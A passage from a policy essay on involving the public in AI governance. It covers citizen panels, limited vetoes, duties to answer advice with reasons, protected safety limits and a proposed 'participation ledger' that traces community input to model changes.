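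Identifying the people concerned is much easier when an organisation already has a list of them, as an employer has of its staff. Even an incomplete list, such as a transplant waiting list, is a better starting point than all of humanity. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose consultation for low-risk AI, citizen panels for medium-risk AI and binding power, including vetoes, for high-risk AI. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify legitimate community representatives. Their scheme would therefore give representatives binding power over high-risk AI, where choosing the wrong representatives would do the most damage.

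Finally, someone has to be accountable for a bad decision. Suppose a panel with binding authority lets a chatbot recommend doses of medicine, and a patient dies after following its advice. The panel has disbanded, and the company says it had no choice. If a court holds the company liable anyway, the company pays for a rule it couldn't refuse, and will probably insist on a veto next time. An expiry date would let a later panel correct the rule, but it wouldn't compensate the patient's family. The company should therefore have to say, before the panel meets, who will pay for any harm and who can suspend the rule.

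### Safety limits and majority preference

In the blog post *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that treats the majority's values as the true ones and pushes minorities to go along with them. Binding votes at Facebook and Anthropic could have removed protections for gay users and people in non-Western cultures. An ordinary majority needs to be unable to remove such protections, much as it cannot remove those in a bill of rights.

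Limits on dangerous help need protection for a different reason. Suppose one user in a million would use a chatbot's answer to build a weapon. A random panel of 1,000 users would almost certainly not include that person, and every member could honestly say that the chatbot's refusals had only been a nuisance. Good briefing could correct this impression, but the harm from a mistake could be permanent. A later panel can reverse a mistaken decision to allow crude jokes, but restoring a limit after someone has released a pathogen would be too late for the victims.

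The company should not necessarily control these limits alone, because it may also want to weaken them, for example to please customers. Ovadya and colleagues list the safety standards for releasing a model among the decisions that may deserve a democratic process. Everyone who bears a risk also has some claim to decide how much of it is acceptable. Experts could measure the risk, and a panel could decide how much to accept. A panel might also be allowed to tighten a limit on its own but need an independent safety body to agree before loosening one. The list of protected limits would have to be short and public, or the company could protect any rule by calling it a safety limit.

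### A duty to answer with reasons

A duty to reply to advice is the least demanding arrangement for an organisation. The panel publishes numbered recommendations in its own words. By a fixed date, the organisation accepts, changes or rejects each one and gives its reasons and evidence. If the organisation has misread the advice, the panel can challenge the reply, and the organisation must respond once more.

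The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain its purpose, say that developers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", which leaves the choice largely to developers. Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to place an independent person or body in the design process to suggest whom to include and check what happens to their input. Developers would have to disclose what stakeholders told them and how they used it, and stakeholders could contest the result.

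This would stop an organisation from dropping advice without explanation, as Anthropic did with most of its public principles. It would also give journalists and courts something to check. But an organisation could still reject advice and give a poor reason, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that explanations alone may not persuade people that they have been treated fairly.

### Adoption unless a published test fails

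A limited veto, or L2 on the Democracy Levels scale, could work as follows:

1. The organisation publishes its grounds for a veto before the panel meets.
2. The panel writes a rule that is precise enough to use without further interpretation.
3. The organisation tests the rule against those grounds and publishes the results.
4. If the rule fails, the panel can revise it once. If it passes, or if the organisation misses the deadline, the rule takes effect.

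The organisation can't invent an objection after seeing an answer it dislikes, or postpone a change indefinitely, as OpenAI could with erotica for adults. The arrangement also still guards against rules that work badly.

The panel's power depends largely on how precise the grounds for a veto are. Outsiders can check a ground such as "The model must not refuse more than 2% of a published set of harmless requests", but "the rule must not damage trust in our products" could justify almost any veto. Someone other than the organisation should judge whether a rule has failed. Even then, the organisation still decides whether to convene a panel at all.

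### Binding power over a narrow question

An organisation that won't let a panel write its rules might let it settle one question, such as whether a chatbot should remember personal details between conversations unless the user objects. The organisation first checks that every option is lawful and technically possible. It then commits in a contract to adopt the panel's choice for, say, two years, and the panel studies the options and votes.

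Letting a panel give a binding answer that expires on a set date prevents the organisation from overruling an answer it dislikes, and the expiry date limits the damage from a bad one. It is also a low-risk way to test whether binding panels work. But the organisation can choose a question it doesn't care about, leave out the option most people want, or get around the answer, as Detroit officials said they could with the council's vote on the facial recognition contract. The commitment should therefore also forbid other changes that would have the same effect as the rejected option, and name events that trigger a new vote, so that the organisation can't avoid the subject later.

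### The participation ledger

None of these arrangements ensures that a change carries over to the next version of a system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a "participation ledger", a record that links what people contributed to what developers changed, in a standard format that software can read. In the paper's example, people at an urban design workshop notice that AI-generated images of public spaces leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs.

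1. The ledger records their comment, along with their consent and any payment terms.
2. When developers change the system in response, they link the change to the comment.
3. They add a test, consisting of a set of prompts and a scoring guide, that shows whether the images now include the paths.
4. They repeat the test on each new version and record the result.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" asking for the feature to be paused until the developers fix it.

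Contributors can also earn credits when their test catches a problem, and an organisation could convert those credits into payment. The ledger adds new entries without overwriting old ones, so that tampering can be detected.

A ledger would have been useful for the disability principle that Anthropic added to Claude's constitution in 2024. A repeatable test could have shown whether the principle changed Claude's answers, and whether the change lasted after the constitution was rewritten in 2026.

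The proposal addresses a gap in existing projects. Mushkani examined public documents from four participatory urban AI projects. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes, and only one gave its payment terms. But nobody has tested the ledger in a long-running public system. Mushkani acknowledges that it isn't a legal instrument, so a voucher can stop a feature only if the organisation has agreed to obey it, for example in a purchasing contract. He also warns that officials could use the records to track critics, that people could submit poor contributions to earn credits, and that organisations could fill in every field without sharing any power.

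The ledger doesn't prove influence either. It records what developers say they changed in response to a comment, and they might have planned the change already. A dated copy of the plan from before the consultation would help. If Pandey and Saxena are right that official records filter out dissent, an organisation might also leave the most basic objections out of the ledger. Even if it recorded them, the format suits some kinds of advice better than others. Developers can write a before-and-after test for missing wheelchair paths, but not for the advice of Amsterdam's Participation Council to stop the project.
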